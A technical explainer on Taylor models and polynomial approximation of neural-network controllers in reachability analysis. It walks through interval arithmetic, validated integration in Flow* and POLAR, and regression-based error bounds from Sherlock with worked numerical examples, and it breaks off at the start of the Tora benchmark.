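# Taylor models and polynomial approximation of neural-network controllers in reachability analysis

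## The verification problem and what a Taylor model is

A neural-network control system is a physical process together with a neural network that controls it. The network reads the state of the process (for example, a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead), computes a command, and reads the state again a fraction of a second later. Engineers train such controllers by reinforcement learning or by having the network imitate a slower conventional controller. Neither method guarantees how the controller will behave in situations that did not come up in training. Reachability analysis can provide such a guarantee by computing a set that contains every state the system can reach from a given range of starting states within a given time. If the set contains no dangerous state, the system is safe for that time.

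The set is useful only if it is reasonably small, and much of the difficulty lies in how the computation handles the network. One family of methods replaces the network with a polynomial and a proven bound on the polynomial's error. This pair is called a Taylor model, which Martin Berz and Kyoko Makino developed well before anyone applied it to neural networks.

### The closed loop

The plant is the physical process being controlled. Its state is a vector x, the command is a vector u, and a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u) gives the state's rate of change. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, define the control loop with a fixed period τ, called a control step. At times 0, τ, 2τ, …, the network N takes the current state as input and outputs u_k = N(x(kτ)). The plant then follows ẋ = f(x, u_k)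 until the next control step begins. Engineers call holding u_k constant in this way a zero-order hold. The definition also allows simple functions before and after the network to rescale its inputs and outputs, and it treats the network's computing time as zero. Some plants are instead given by a difference equation, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), which does not describe the motion between control steps.

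A function f has Lipschitz constant L on a region if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for any two points x and y in the region, which means that its output changes by at most L times as much as its input. If f has such a constant near every point, the plant has exactly one motion from each state under a constant command, so the current state and the command determine its future motion.

The controllers are feedforward networks, meaning that data passes through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the result. Three activation functions matter here:

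- ReLU, the rectified linear unit: max(y, 0).
- The sigmoid: 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.
- The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

The activation functions are the network's only source of nonlinearity, because everything else in it is a weighted sum. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh have Lipschitz constants of 1, 1/4 and 1, respectively. ReLU has no derivative at zero, which causes trouble for any method that uses derivatives.

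### Safety, goals and one-sided answers

The reachable set at time t is the set of all states that the closed loop can be in at time t when it starts in X₀, the set of allowed initial states. Schilling and colleagues distinguish two questions about it. The must-not-reach question is whether no trajectory ever enters a set Y of bad states. The must-reach question is whether every trajectory reaches Y, which is now a set of goal states.

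ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition of verification tools, has benchmarks of both kinds. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons and a control period of 0.1 seconds. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds (50 control steps) the distance between the cars has to stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. This has to hold for every initial position of the lead car between 90 and 110 and of the follower between 10 and 11, and for small ranges of both speeds. In a goal-reaching benchmark, a network steadies a cart on a spring by swinging a weight inside the cart. The cart has to reach a target region within five seconds (ten control steps) from a box of starting states a few hundredths wide.

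Simulation cannot settle either question because it tests only finitely many of the infinitely many initial states. Tools therefore compute an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set. If the enclosure for the whole period contains no bad states, the system is safe. If the enclosure over some time interval lies entirely inside the goal, every trajectory reaches the goal. If neither holds, the result is inconclusive. The method in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) returns PROVEN or UNKNOWN, where UNKNOWN can mean either that the system is unsafe or that it is safe but the enclosure is too loose to prove it.

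Tools need another method to find real violations. CORA, one of the four entrants in 2026, first simulates random runs. If a run violates the specification, CORA repeats it with reachability analysis, because ordinary simulation is only approximate.

### Why not compute the exact set?

Reachability for neural-network control systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, even for a plant that only adopts the network's output as its next state. The proof builds a ReLU network that imitates a two-counter machine, a very simple computer with a program and two counters that it can increase, decrease and test for zero. The network's three inputs are the current program line and the two counter values, and one pass through the network carries out one instruction.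 Deciding whether the loop ever reaches the line marked "stop" therefore means solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The result holds even with six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single initial state.

This proof needs an unlimited number of control steps. Verification tools fix the number in advance, but computing the exact reachable set is still difficult. With a ReLU network and a piecewise-linear discrete-time plant, the exact set after finitely many steps is a union of polytopes (flat-sided solids), but their number may grow exponentially with the size of the network. Sigmoids are harder to handle because, as Xie and Alanwar show, finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities cannot describe the graph of a sigmoid over an interval. No polynomial map of any degree sends a box exactly onto that graph, so a polynomial method can only enclose it from outside.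 A nonlinear differential equation also usually has no closed-form solution.

Tools work forward one step at a time. If a computed set contains every state reachable after k steps, and the next computation encloses everything that can follow from that set, then the result contains every state reachable after k + 1 steps. By induction, the enclosures are valid throughout. However, each step starts from the enlarged set of the step before, so later steps propagate any unreachable states in that set as if they were reachable.

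### Intervals and zonotopes

An interval [a, b] stands for all numbers from a to b, and a box is a list of intervals, one for each coordinate. Interval arithmetic computes with intervals by taking worst cases, so [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d] and [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]. It is fast and always valid, but it treats every occurrence of a variable as a separate variable, which is called the dependency problem. *A library of Taylor models for PVS automatic proof checker* gives the simplest example. For x between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1].

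A second weakness of boxes is their shape. When the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. Rotating that box by 45 degrees and enclosing it again widens it by another factor of √2. After eight rotations, the true square is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times too wide. This growth from repeatedly enclosing a set in a simpler shape is called the wrapping effect.

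Zonotopes avoid this problem for rotations. A zonotope is the set of points c + ζ₁g₁ + … + ζ_p g_p, where c is a centre, the g_j are fixed vectors called generators, and each ζ_j ranges independently over [−1, 1]. A box is the special case in which every generator points along an axis. Schilling and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with centre (2, 1.5) and generators (−0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8), (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3). Its first coordinate ranges over 2 ± 1.2, where 1.2 is the sum of the absolute values of the generators' first entries. Its second coordinate likewise ranges over 1.5 ± 1.4. Multiplying the centre and each generator by a matrix gives the exact image of the zonotope, so a network's weighted sums introduce no error. Only the activation functions bend the set, and the method has to enclose the result in a new zonotope.

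### Taylor models

A Taylor model of a function f on a domain D is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I is an interval, called the remainder, such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. The graph of f therefore lies within a band of constant width around the graph of p.

For tanh on [−1, 1], the first terms of the Taylor expansion at zero give the polynomial x − x³/3. The derivative of tanh x is 1 − tanh²x and that of the polynomial is 1 − x², so the error, tanh x minus the polynomial, has derivative x² − tanh²x, which is never negative. The error is therefore largest in magnitude at the ends of the interval, where it is just under 0.095, so (x − x³/3, [−0.095, 0.095]) is a Taylor model of tanh on [−1, 1]. The bound holds at every point of the interval, which sampling alone could not establish.

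A Taylor model can use any polynomial, not just a Taylor expansion, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *POLAR-Express*. ReLU has no Taylor expansion at zero, but 0.5x + 0.25 with remainder [−0.25, 0.25] is a valid Taylor model of it on [−1, 1]. Even for smooth functions, a Taylor expansion can be a bad choice because it is accurate near one point but may be very inaccurate further away. Xie and Alanwar compared two degree-10 enclosures of 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1]. The one with a Taylor polynomial was about 3 × 10⁷ times as wide as the true range, while the one with a Chebyshev polynomial, which takes account of the whole interval, was 1.3 times as wide.

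Taylor models are convenient because one can calculate with them. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, state the rules. Let f have the Taylor model (p_f, I_f) and g the Taylor model (p_g, I_g), both on the same domain. Their sum has the model

(p_f + p_g, I_f + I_g).

Multiplication needs more care, because the product of two polynomials has a higher degree than either, and without a limit the degree would grow at every operation. One fixes a maximum degree k, called the order. Let r be the part of p_f·p_g that consists of terms of degree above k, and let B(q) be an interval that contains the range of a polynomial q on the domain. The product then has the model

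(p_f·p_g − r, I_f·B(p_g) + B(p_f)·I_g + I_f·I_g + B(r)).

Truncation removes the high-degree terms from the polynomial and adds an interval bound on them to the remainder. The enclosure still contains every value it did before, but it no longer records how those terms depended on x.

Suppose two order-1 Taylor models on the domain [−1, 1] are 1 + 0.5x + [−0.1, 0.1] and 2 − 0.2x + [−0.05, 0.05]. Their polynomials multiply to 2 + 0.8x − 0.1x². The squared term exceeds order 1, so its range, [−0.1, 0], goes into the remainder. Multiplying each model's remainder by the range of the other's polynomial adds ±0.22 and ±0.075, and multiplying the two remainders adds ±0.005, for a total of ±0.3. The product is therefore 2 + 0.8x + [−0.4, 0.3]. At order 2, the squared term would stay in the polynomial and the remainder would be [−0.3, 0.3].

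Similar rules cover integration and the insertion of one Taylor model into another, so a method can handle a plant's equation in the same arithmetic. A higher order keeps more of the dependence but takes more computation. Shen and Chou (2026) note in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that the number of polynomial terms grows combinatorially with the order and the number of state variables. They restrict their own Taylor models to linear or nearly linear polynomials so that the computation runs fast on graphics processors.

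### Range enclosures and function enclosures

A controller's output can be enclosed in two ways. A range enclosure is a set that contains every command the network can issue while the state is in a given region. A function enclosure, such as a Taylor model of the network, bounds the command separately for each state. The distinction matters once the command is fed back into the plant.

Consider a plant with one state variable x, which can start anywhere in [−1, 1] and follows the rule x′ = x − 0.5u, where u is the network's output and x′ is the state one control step later. Suppose we have proved that u lies in x + [−0.1, 0.1] for every x in [−1, 1]. This is a Taylor model of the network, with polynomial x and remainder [−0.1, 0.1].

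A range enclosure keeps only the fact that u lies in [−1.1, 1.1]. Interval arithmetic then gives

x′ ∈ [−1, 1] − 0.5·[−1.1, 1.1] = [−1.55, 1.55],

and the state appears to spread. With the function enclosure the same step is

x′ ∈ x − 0.5·(x + [−0.1, 0.1]) = 0.5x + [−0.05, 0.05],

which lies in [−0.55, 0.55]. The excess in the first answer comes from impossible pairs. The value 1.55 requires x = 1 together with u = −1.1, but at x = 1 this network never outputs less than 0.9. If the state must stay below 1.2, the interval computation returns UNKNOWN and the Taylor model proves the property for this step.

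For a second step, assume that the same enclosure of u also holds outside [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic needs this assumption because its set now extends to 1.55, and it gives [−1.55, 1.55] − 0.5·[−1.65, 1.65] = [−2.375, 2.375]. The Taylor model does not need the assumption because its set is still well inside [−1, 1].

The order of operations, however, affects the size of the bound. Let x₀ be the initial state and x₁ ∈ 0.5x₀ + [−0.05, 0.05] the state after one step. Standard arithmetic first writes the command in terms of x₀, as 0.5x₀ + [−0.15, 0.15], and then subtracts half of it from x₁, which gives 0.25x₀ + [−0.125, 0.125], or [−0.375, 0.375]. Simplifying the rule first, to x₂ ∈ 0.5x₁ + [−0.05, 0.05], and then inserting x₁ gives 0.25x₀ + [−0.075, 0.075], or [−0.325, 0.325]. No smaller set would be valid, because the controller u = x − 0.1 satisfies the assumed bound and takes the state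 from 1 to 0.55 and then to 0.325.

The gap between 0.375 and 0.325 again comes from the dependency problem, this time inside the remainder. The error in x₁ affects both the state and the command, and half of it should cancel, but once the error becomes an interval, standard interval arithmetic treats it as two unrelated errors. The differences become large over more steps. The table gives the largest absolute value of the state that each computation allows, if the enclosure of u holds everywhere.

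| Control steps | Intervals | Taylor model, standard arithmetic | Taylor model, rule simplified first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.375 | 0.375 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 8.25 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 63.3 | 5.67 | 0.10 |

The true loop halves the state at each step, apart from a small error. Intervals multiply the bound on the state by about 1.5 per step, because they add the effect of the command where the real controller subtracts it. Range enclosures can do particularly badly with feedback because a stabilising controller works by opposing the state, and a range enclosure discards that relation. The middle column shows that a function enclosure only partly solves the problem. Its polynomial part shrinks correctly, but its remainder also grows by about 1.5 times per step and eventually dominates. Much of the later work on these methods aims to keep remainders small, both from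 one control step to the next and between the layers of the network.

Cutting the initial set into pieces can tighten a range enclosure. If [−1, 1] is split into 20 equal pieces, the interval computation gives [−0.6, 0.6] after the first step, close to the Taylor model's result. But with six state variables, 20 pieces per coordinate make 64 million pieces, so splitting alone is practical only for small problems.

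Early tools mostly took the range approach, which is practical because one can join an existing network analyser to an existing analyser of differential equations, and the combination is valid because each part is. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, attribute the move to approximating the network's function to the rapidly compounding errors of such combinations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that range methods often perform well on simple cases, and that function enclosures often require heavy computation because they use polynomials in many variables. They expect function enclosures to be worth the extra computation when the initial set is large, the plant is strongly nonlinear or the time horizon is long.

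## Computing the plant's motion and inserting the controller

Besides a Taylor model of the network, the analysis needs an enclosure of the plant's motion between two control times, also as a function of the state at the start of that motion. Validated integration provides this enclosure by computing a set that provably contains the solution of the plant's differential equation.

Interval methods for computing a plant's motion had existed for more than 40 years when Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, named the dependency problem and the wrapping effect as reasons the methods' bounds can become far too wide. Taylor models, Berz and Makino's alternative, came out of particle-beam physics. According to Makino and Berz, in *Recent Advances in the Validated Integration of ODEs*, the Taylor model approach can follow large sets of starting points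 with very little overestimation. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, extended it to systems that switch between several differential equations, such as a patient on an insulin pump that changes its dosing rule. This work led to the tool Flow*, and Chen (2015) details its algorithms in *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models*.

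### The polynomial for one time step

Flow* divides the time horizon into short time steps and computes one flowpipe for each, that is, an enclosure of all states that the plant passes through during that step. Consider a step from time 0 to time h that starts in the state x₀. A function x(t) solves ẋ = f(x) from x₀ exactly when

x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(x(s)) ds.

The Picard operator P maps any function g to the function P(g)(t) = x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ f(g(s)) ds. A solution of the plant's differential equation is a function that P leaves unchanged. To find a good polynomial approximation of it, one starts from the constant function x₀ and applies P repeatedly, dropping all terms above the chosen order.

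Take the plant ẋ = −x + u with a constant command u, so that the state drifts towards u. Keeping powers of t up to the second gives

- g₀ = x₀
- g₁ = x₀ − (x₀ − u)t
- g₂ = x₀ − (x₀ − u)t + (x₀ − u)t²/2.

The exact solution is u + (x₀ − u)e^(−t), and g₂ agrees with it up to the t² term. We can therefore use p = g₂ as the polynomial part of the Taylor model.

The procedure works the same way when no formula is available. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with ẋ = 1 + x², where repeated squaring would soon produce very high powers. If terms above total degree 4 are dropped, the iteration settles after two rounds on x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3. If the plant's equation contains a sine or an exponential, Flow* first replaces that function with a Taylor model over the current set of states.

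### The remainder for one time step

The polynomial p still needs an error bound. The integrator picks a trial interval I and applies P to the whole band p + I. If P maps every function in the band back into the band, the band contains the true solution.

Chen derives this from Schauder's fixed-point theorem, but there is also an elementary argument. Applying P repeatedly, starting from p, gives a sequence of functions that all stay inside the band. If the plant is locally Lipschitz, this sequence converges to the solution, so the solution also lies inside the band. The check also proves that the solution exists for the whole time step. This is not guaranteed in general, since solutions of ẋ = 1 + x² become infinite in finite time.

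For ẋ = −x + u, suppose that |x₀ − u| is at most c, and guess the remainder [−r, r]. Any function in the band has the form p + e, where the error e(s) never exceeds r in absolute value. Applying P gives

P(p + e)(t) = p(t) − (x₀ − u)t³/6 − ∫₀ᵗ e(s) ds.

The cubic term comes from truncating the polynomial, and its size is at most ch³/6. The integral is at most hr. The band therefore maps into itself if ch³/6 + hr ≤ r, which means

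r ≥ ch³ / (6(1 − h)).

If x₀ and u both lie in [−1, 1], then c = 2, and a time step of h = 0.1 needs a radius of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. The polynomial's true error is at most about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, so the bound is only slightly loose.

A tool has no such formula for a general plant, so it has to search for a radius that works. In the example, a guess of 3 × 10⁻⁴ fails because P returns a larger radius, 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. Flow* then enlarges the guess and tries again, stopping if the guess passes a preset limit. A guess of 10⁻³ succeeds, with P returning 4.3 × 10⁻⁴. This smaller radius is also valid, because the true solution lies in the band and P leaves it unchanged, so it must also lie in the band's image. Two more applications of P reduce the radius to 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ and then to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. In one of Chen's two-variable examples, the remainder of the second variable falls from a guess of ±0.1 to ±0.006 and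 then to ±0.0003.

The search can also fail no matter how large the guess is. When h is 1 or more, no radius satisfies the inequality above unless x₀ = u, and raising the polynomial's order does not help. The only remedy is a shorter time step. For a 12-variable model of blood-vessel growth, Chen and colleagues had to use steps of 10⁻⁸ because the construction failed with larger ones.

Once the integrator has a valid remainder, it sets t = h to get the states at the end of the step. In the example these are

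x(h) ∈ 0.905x₀ + 0.095u + [−0.00037, 0.00037].

The next time step starts from this Taylor model. The integrator computes a new polynomial in terms of the state at the start of that step and then inserts the Taylor model for that state. Each flowpipe therefore remains a function of the original x₀.

### The closed-loop algorithm

Let X_j be the Taylor model, in the variable x₀, of the state at the start of control step j. The algorithm that Huang and colleagues use in their tool POLAR repeats four operations:

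1. Enclose the network's output over X_j in a Taylor model U_j, whose variable is again the initial state x₀.
2. Add the command to the plant as an extra state variable with derivative zero. The equations become ẋ = f(x, u) and u̇ = 0, with x starting in X_j and u in U_j.
3. Integrate these equations over the control step, usually in several shorter time steps, and store the flowpipes.
4. Evaluate the last flowpipe at its end time. The result is X_{j+1}, the starting set for the next control step.

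The equation u̇ = 0 expresses the zero-order hold. It also lets the integrator handle an uncertain command like any other uncertain initial value. For a plant given by a difference equation, a single evaluation of f in Taylor-model arithmetic replaces the integration.

Continuing the example, let x₀ range over [−1, 1], let the control step last 1 time unit, and suppose we have proved that the network's output lies in −0.5x₀ + [−0.1, 0.1]. Ten time steps of 0.1 then give

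x(1) ∈ 0.053x₀ + [−0.066, 0.066],

so the state ends up within ±0.12. Most of the remainder comes from the uncertainty about the network. The ten integration steps contribute less than 0.003.

### Why the result is sound

Huang and colleagues prove that, for every initial state x₀ and every time within the horizon, the flowpipe evaluated at that x₀ and time contains the state that the loop reaches from x₀. This is stronger than proving that the computed sets contain the reachable sets.

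The proof is by induction over the control steps. At time zero the Taylor model is x₀ with no remainder, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds at the start of control step j. Fix an initial state x₀ and let x be the state actually reached from it, which by assumption lies in X_j evaluated at x₀. The enclosure of the network is valid for every state in that set, so the command N(x) lies in U_j evaluated at the same x₀. The pair (x, N(x)) is therefore one of the starting points that the integrator has to cover for this x₀. The integrator's flowpipes contain the motion from every such point, including the actual motion. Evaluating them at the end of the control step gives the claim for step j + 1. Since x₀ was arbitrary, the claim holds for all initial states.

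This argument holds for any method of enclosing the network, as long as U_j is a valid Taylor model. Tools that treat the network very differently can therefore share the same loop.

The argument assumes that the software computes correctly. Chen and colleagues built their implementation on a guaranteed interval library, which accounts for rounding errors, but a bug elsewhere in the code could invalidate a result. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) objects that reachability tools are highly tuned numerical programs that nobody has formally verified. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues construct Taylor models inside KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion. The polynomial again comes from Picard iteration, but the remainder's bounds can now change over time. The prover has to show that, as long as the error is within the bounds,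 its rate of change lies between those of the lower and upper bounds, so the error cannot escape.

One of their examples is a jet-engine model with a command that changes every 0.1 time units. They also represent this command as a constant state variable. When the first variable starts within ±0.3, its proven error bound reaches about ±0.029 by the end of that period. None of the examples has a neural network. The authors checked the last step, whether one set contains another, by looking at a plot, although they also give a rule for proving it.

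### The cost of boxing the controller's input

Many network analysers accept only a box as input. To use one, the algorithm has to convert the Taylor model X_j into a separate interval for each state variable, which discards any relation between the variables. Suppose that x₁ = x₀ and x₂ = −x₀, with x₀ in [−1, 1], and that the controller computes u = x₁ + x₂. The reachable states form a diagonal line on which the command is always 0. The smallest box around that line is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], over which the command ranges from −2 to 2. Even an exact analysis of the network would give this wider range, because the box does not preserve the relation x₂ = −x₁.

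If the analyser also returns only a range enclosure, it loses the relation between state and command. In the example with ẋ = −x + u, the bound on the state after one control step would then grow from ±0.12 to ±0.75.

A method can box the input and still avoid most of this damage. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, find a polynomial and an error interval that together enclose the network's output over a region of states, then insert the Taylor model of the state into that polynomial. On the diagonal line, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ becomes x₀ − x₀ = 0, the correct value. The extra states in the box matter only because the polynomial has to fit the network over a larger region, which can widen the error interval.

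Dutta and colleagues compared the two approaches on Tora, the cart-on-a-spring system. The plant has four state variables, the controller has 300 neurons, and the initial set was only 0.01 wide in each variable. When they combined Flow* with Sherlock, a tool that computes a network's output range, after two control steps the enclosure was too large for Flow* to continue. With the polynomial enclosure, the computation completed all 20 control steps and the result stayed close to simulated trajectories. Sherlock finds output ranges by solving optimisation problems, which usually makes them tight, so boxing is more likely to have caused the failure than poor analysis of the network.

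### Preconditioning and shrink wrapping

Taylor models do not entirely remove the wrapping effect, because the remainder is a box. The remainder grows like any other box when the plant rotates the state, even if the polynomial part is exact.

Preconditioning reduces this growth by changing coordinates before each step. It writes the state as x = c + Ay, where c is the centre of the current set, A is an invertible matrix, and each coordinate of y ranges over an interval within [−1, 1]. If A rotates with the plant, the remainder keeps its shape in the y coordinates and does not grow.

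Bünger (2021), in *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation and test cases*, credits Makino and Berz with inventing the technique and reviews their variants, which differ in how they choose A. Parallelepiped preconditioning takes A from the linear part of the motion, so the coordinates follow the set closely. But a motion that squeezes the set can make the columns of A almost parallel, and inverting such a matrix magnifies errors. To counter this, "blunting" widens the angles between the columns, while QR preconditioning replaces them with perpendicular ones, which fit the set less closely but are safe to invert.

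Centring the variables also helps with ordinary multiplication. Chen multiplies −x + x² by 1 + 2x − x² for x between 2 and 4, giving each factor a remainder of ±0.1 and keeping terms up to order 2. The remainder of the product is 413 wide. Writing the same factors in terms of y = x − 3, which ranges over [−1, 1], reduces the width to 23. The discarded terms then contain powers of y, which never exceed 1 in absolute value, whereas x⁴ reaches 256. Preconditioning can also be used between the layers of a network. Symbolic remainders also limit wrapping, by storing an interval together with the matrices that act on it.

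Shrink wrapping, also due to Makino and Berz, moves the remainder into the polynomial. It enlarges the polynomial just enough to cover the range of the old polynomial plus its remainder, then sets the remainder to zero. For instance, if x₀ is in [−1, 1], 0.5x₀ + [−0.05, 0.05] has the range [−0.55, 0.55], and so does 0.55x₀ with no remainder. Later steps can then handle the whole set as a polynomial, without having to enclose the old remainder in a new box.

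After shrink wrapping, however, x₀ no longer identifies the initial state. At x₀ = 0, the original Taylor model allows any value between −0.05 and 0.05, but the new one allows only 0. The set as a whole is still a valid enclosure and can preserve relations between state variables, but the guarantee no longer holds for each individual initial state. The method is also easy to get wrong when there are several variables. In *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited*, Bünger (2017) gave examples that exposed a flaw in Makino and Berz's original theorem, and corrected it.

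### Why order, width and horizon are expensive

A polynomial of degree k in n variables can have up to (n + k)!/(n!·k!) terms. The maximum is 15 for two variables at degree 4, 1,820 for 12 variables at degree 4, and 125,970 for 12 variables at degree 8. Each state variable needs its own polynomial, and integration multiplies these polynomials many times. Flow* limits the number of terms by moving those with a negligible range into the remainder.

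Chen also reduced the work of shrinking the remainder. The polynomial does not change during this process, so Flow* calculates the intervals that depend on it once and reuses them. For 100 flowpipes of a two-variable jet-engine model, this cut the running time from 9.2 to 2.3 seconds at order 5 and from 313 to 47 seconds at order 11. Order 11 still took about 20 times as long as order 5.

Wide initial sets require high orders. If a method keeps terms up to degree k, doubling the width of the initial set multiplies the discarded terms of degree k + 1 in the initial state by 2^(k+1), or 32 at order 4. Huang and colleagues observed the effect on a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 control steps. At order 4, widening the initial range of six variables from ±0.05 to ±0.4 raised POLAR's running time from 270 to 1,271 seconds and made the remainder for the altitude about 600 times as wide.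 At ±0.4, POLAR failed to complete the 50 steps with orders 2 and 3.

Still, interval methods handle wide sets even less well. Chen compared Flow* with VNODE-LP, an interval-based integrator, on a predator–prey model that starts near (5, 2) and runs for four time units. When both populations could start up to 0.05 from these values, the final enclosure of the prey population was 0.077 wide with Taylor models and 0.206 wide with VNODE-LP. When they could start up to 0.1 away, the Taylor models gave a width of 0.157 and VNODE-LP failed. But VNODE-LP was faster and tighter for a single starting point, because there was no dependence on the initial state to track.

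Errors accumulate over a long horizon because each time step adds a new error and carries the old ones forward. Chen followed the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of atmospheric convection with three variables, starting from a box of initial states 0.002 wide. After 6.5 time units, or more than 2,000 time steps, the enclosure of the first variable was 0.9 wide. The computation took 768 seconds at order 8. Some of this growth in width is real, since nearby trajectories of a chaotic system separate quickly, and no enclosure method can remove that part.

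Longer time steps reduce the number of steps but increase the error of each one. Flow* can adjust the step size during the computation, lengthening the step by 10 percent while the remainder stays below a chosen threshold and halving it when the remainder exceeds the threshold. In Chen's experiment on a model of a chemical reaction, this reduced the running time from 15.9 to 4.7 seconds but made the final enclosure of the first variable about 18 percent wider.

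## Fitting a polynomial to the whole network by regression

The closed-loop algorithm needs a new Taylor model of the network at the start of every control step. To build it, Dutta and colleagues run the network on sample states, fit a polynomial to the outputs by regression, and then prove a bound on the difference between the network and the polynomial. The fit itself needs no guarantee, because a poor polynomial only makes the error interval wider. Proving the bound is the hard part, and for this they extended Sherlock, their tool for computing the output range of a ReLU network.

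### The fit

The method samples states from a box that contains the current set of states. A polynomial of a given degree is a weighted sum of fixed terms such as x₁, x₁x₂ and x₂², so finding the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors is a linear least-squares problem, which standard software solves quickly.

Plain least squares often produced large coefficients, and bounding the error then took a lot of computation. Dutta and colleagues therefore use ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients. They also fit one degree at a time. They start with a linear function, fit purely quadratic terms to the remaining error, and continue until the largest error at the samples is small enough.

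Take the smallest possible ReLU network, N(x) = max(x, 0), on [−1, 1]. With many evenly spaced samples and no penalty, a least-squares fit of degree 2 gives about

p(x) = 0.094 + 0.5x + 0.469x².

The error N(x) − p(x) ranges from −0.0938 at x = 0 to 0.0396 at x = ±0.53, so the band around p has to be 0.133 wide. Regression minimises the average squared error, whereas a Taylor model needs a small worst-case error. The difference is slight here, since even the best possible quadratic would need a band 0.125 wide.

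### Why the error bound takes two steps

For this one-neuron network, calculus gives the error exactly. A network with hundreds of neurons may have very many linear regions, and the largest error could be in any of them.

Enclosing the network and the polynomial separately and subtracting the results gives a crude bound on the error. In the example, N lies in [0, 1] and p in [−0.04, 1.06], so the error N − p lies in [−1.06, 1.04]. This bound is valid but too wide to be useful, because the subtraction combines values of the two functions from different states. A useful bound requires searching for the worst error with the same x in both functions.

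Without the polynomial, such a search is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record which neurons are active. MILP solvers are mature, although their worst-case running time is exponential. Subtracting a polynomial of degree 2 or more also makes the problem nonlinear, and Dutta and colleagues judged the result far too large for the solvers of the time, even for tiny networks.

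They therefore put a piecewise-linear function g between the two. If g stays within ε of p everywhere in the box, then

|N(x) − p(x)| ≤ |N(x) − g(x)| + ε,

and the first term on the right involves only piecewise-linear functions, so a MILP can bound it.

To build g, the algorithm picks a point in the box and computes the tangent plane of p there. It draws a small box around the point and enlarges this box one side at a time, as long as a range computation shows that p stays within ε of the plane. It then removes this piece from the region still to be covered and picks another point. If the first small box fails the check, the algorithm raises ε. The pieces it has already built remain valid because they satisfy the stricter tolerance.

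If g in the example has four pieces, each 0.5 wide, with the tangent taken at the middle of each piece, then ε is 0.0293 and N − g ranges over [−0.0645, 0.0684]. The certified error interval is therefore [−0.0938, 0.0977], whose upper end is more than twice the true value of 0.0396. With 20 pieces, ε falls to 0.0012 and the interval becomes [−0.0938, 0.0414], which is nearly exact. However, each piece adds a whole-number variable, which makes the optimisation problem larger.

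The number of pieces needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the width of the pieces divides ε by about four, but with n inputs it multiplies the number of pieces by 2ⁿ. Dutta and colleagues reduce this number by writing p as a sum of smaller polynomials and approximating each separately, giving each a share of the total tolerance. A term of degree 2 contains at most two variables, so a quadratic in many variables splits into parts that each need pieces in at most two dimensions.

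### Bounding the gap to the network

Let y be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU neuron, bias included, and z the neuron's output. With a variable t that must be 0 or 1 and a sufficiently large constant M, four linear constraints describe the neuron exactly:

z ≥ y, z ≥ 0, z ≤ y + Mt, z ≤ M(1 − t).

The first and third constraints force z = y when t = 0, and the second and fourth force z = 0 when t = 1. Encoding g requires one such 0–1 variable per piece. Exactly one of these variables equals 1, and it selects the linear formula that applies.

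Maximising N − g directly under these constraints can be slow, so Sherlock alternates between a fast local search and an exact global check. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) introduced this procedure for output ranges. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same neurons stay active, so the local search starts from a sample point and solves an ordinary linear program to find the best point in the current region. It repeats this from each new point until it can make no more progress, reaching some value v. The MILP solver then checks whether any point in the box reaches v + δ, for a small tolerance δ. If one does, the local search resumes from that point. If none does, v + δ is a proven upper bound, at most δ above the true maximum. Each point found this way raises the value by at least δ, so the procedure must end. The lower bound works the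 same way.

Combining local search with MILP saves time mainly on large networks. In *Sherlock*, Dutta, Kushner and colleagues compared the combination with a single MILP for computing output ranges. On one processor core, a network with 19 layers and 3,057 neurons took 1 hour 7 minutes with the local search and 15 hours without it. On several small networks, the single MILP was slightly faster. Sherlock uses the commercial solver Gurobi, which works in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the bounds hold only up to the solver's numerical tolerances.

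### The rotating-mass benchmark

Tora, the cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside it, shows what the polynomial adds. The cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ and the arm's angle x₃ and angular velocity x₄ follow

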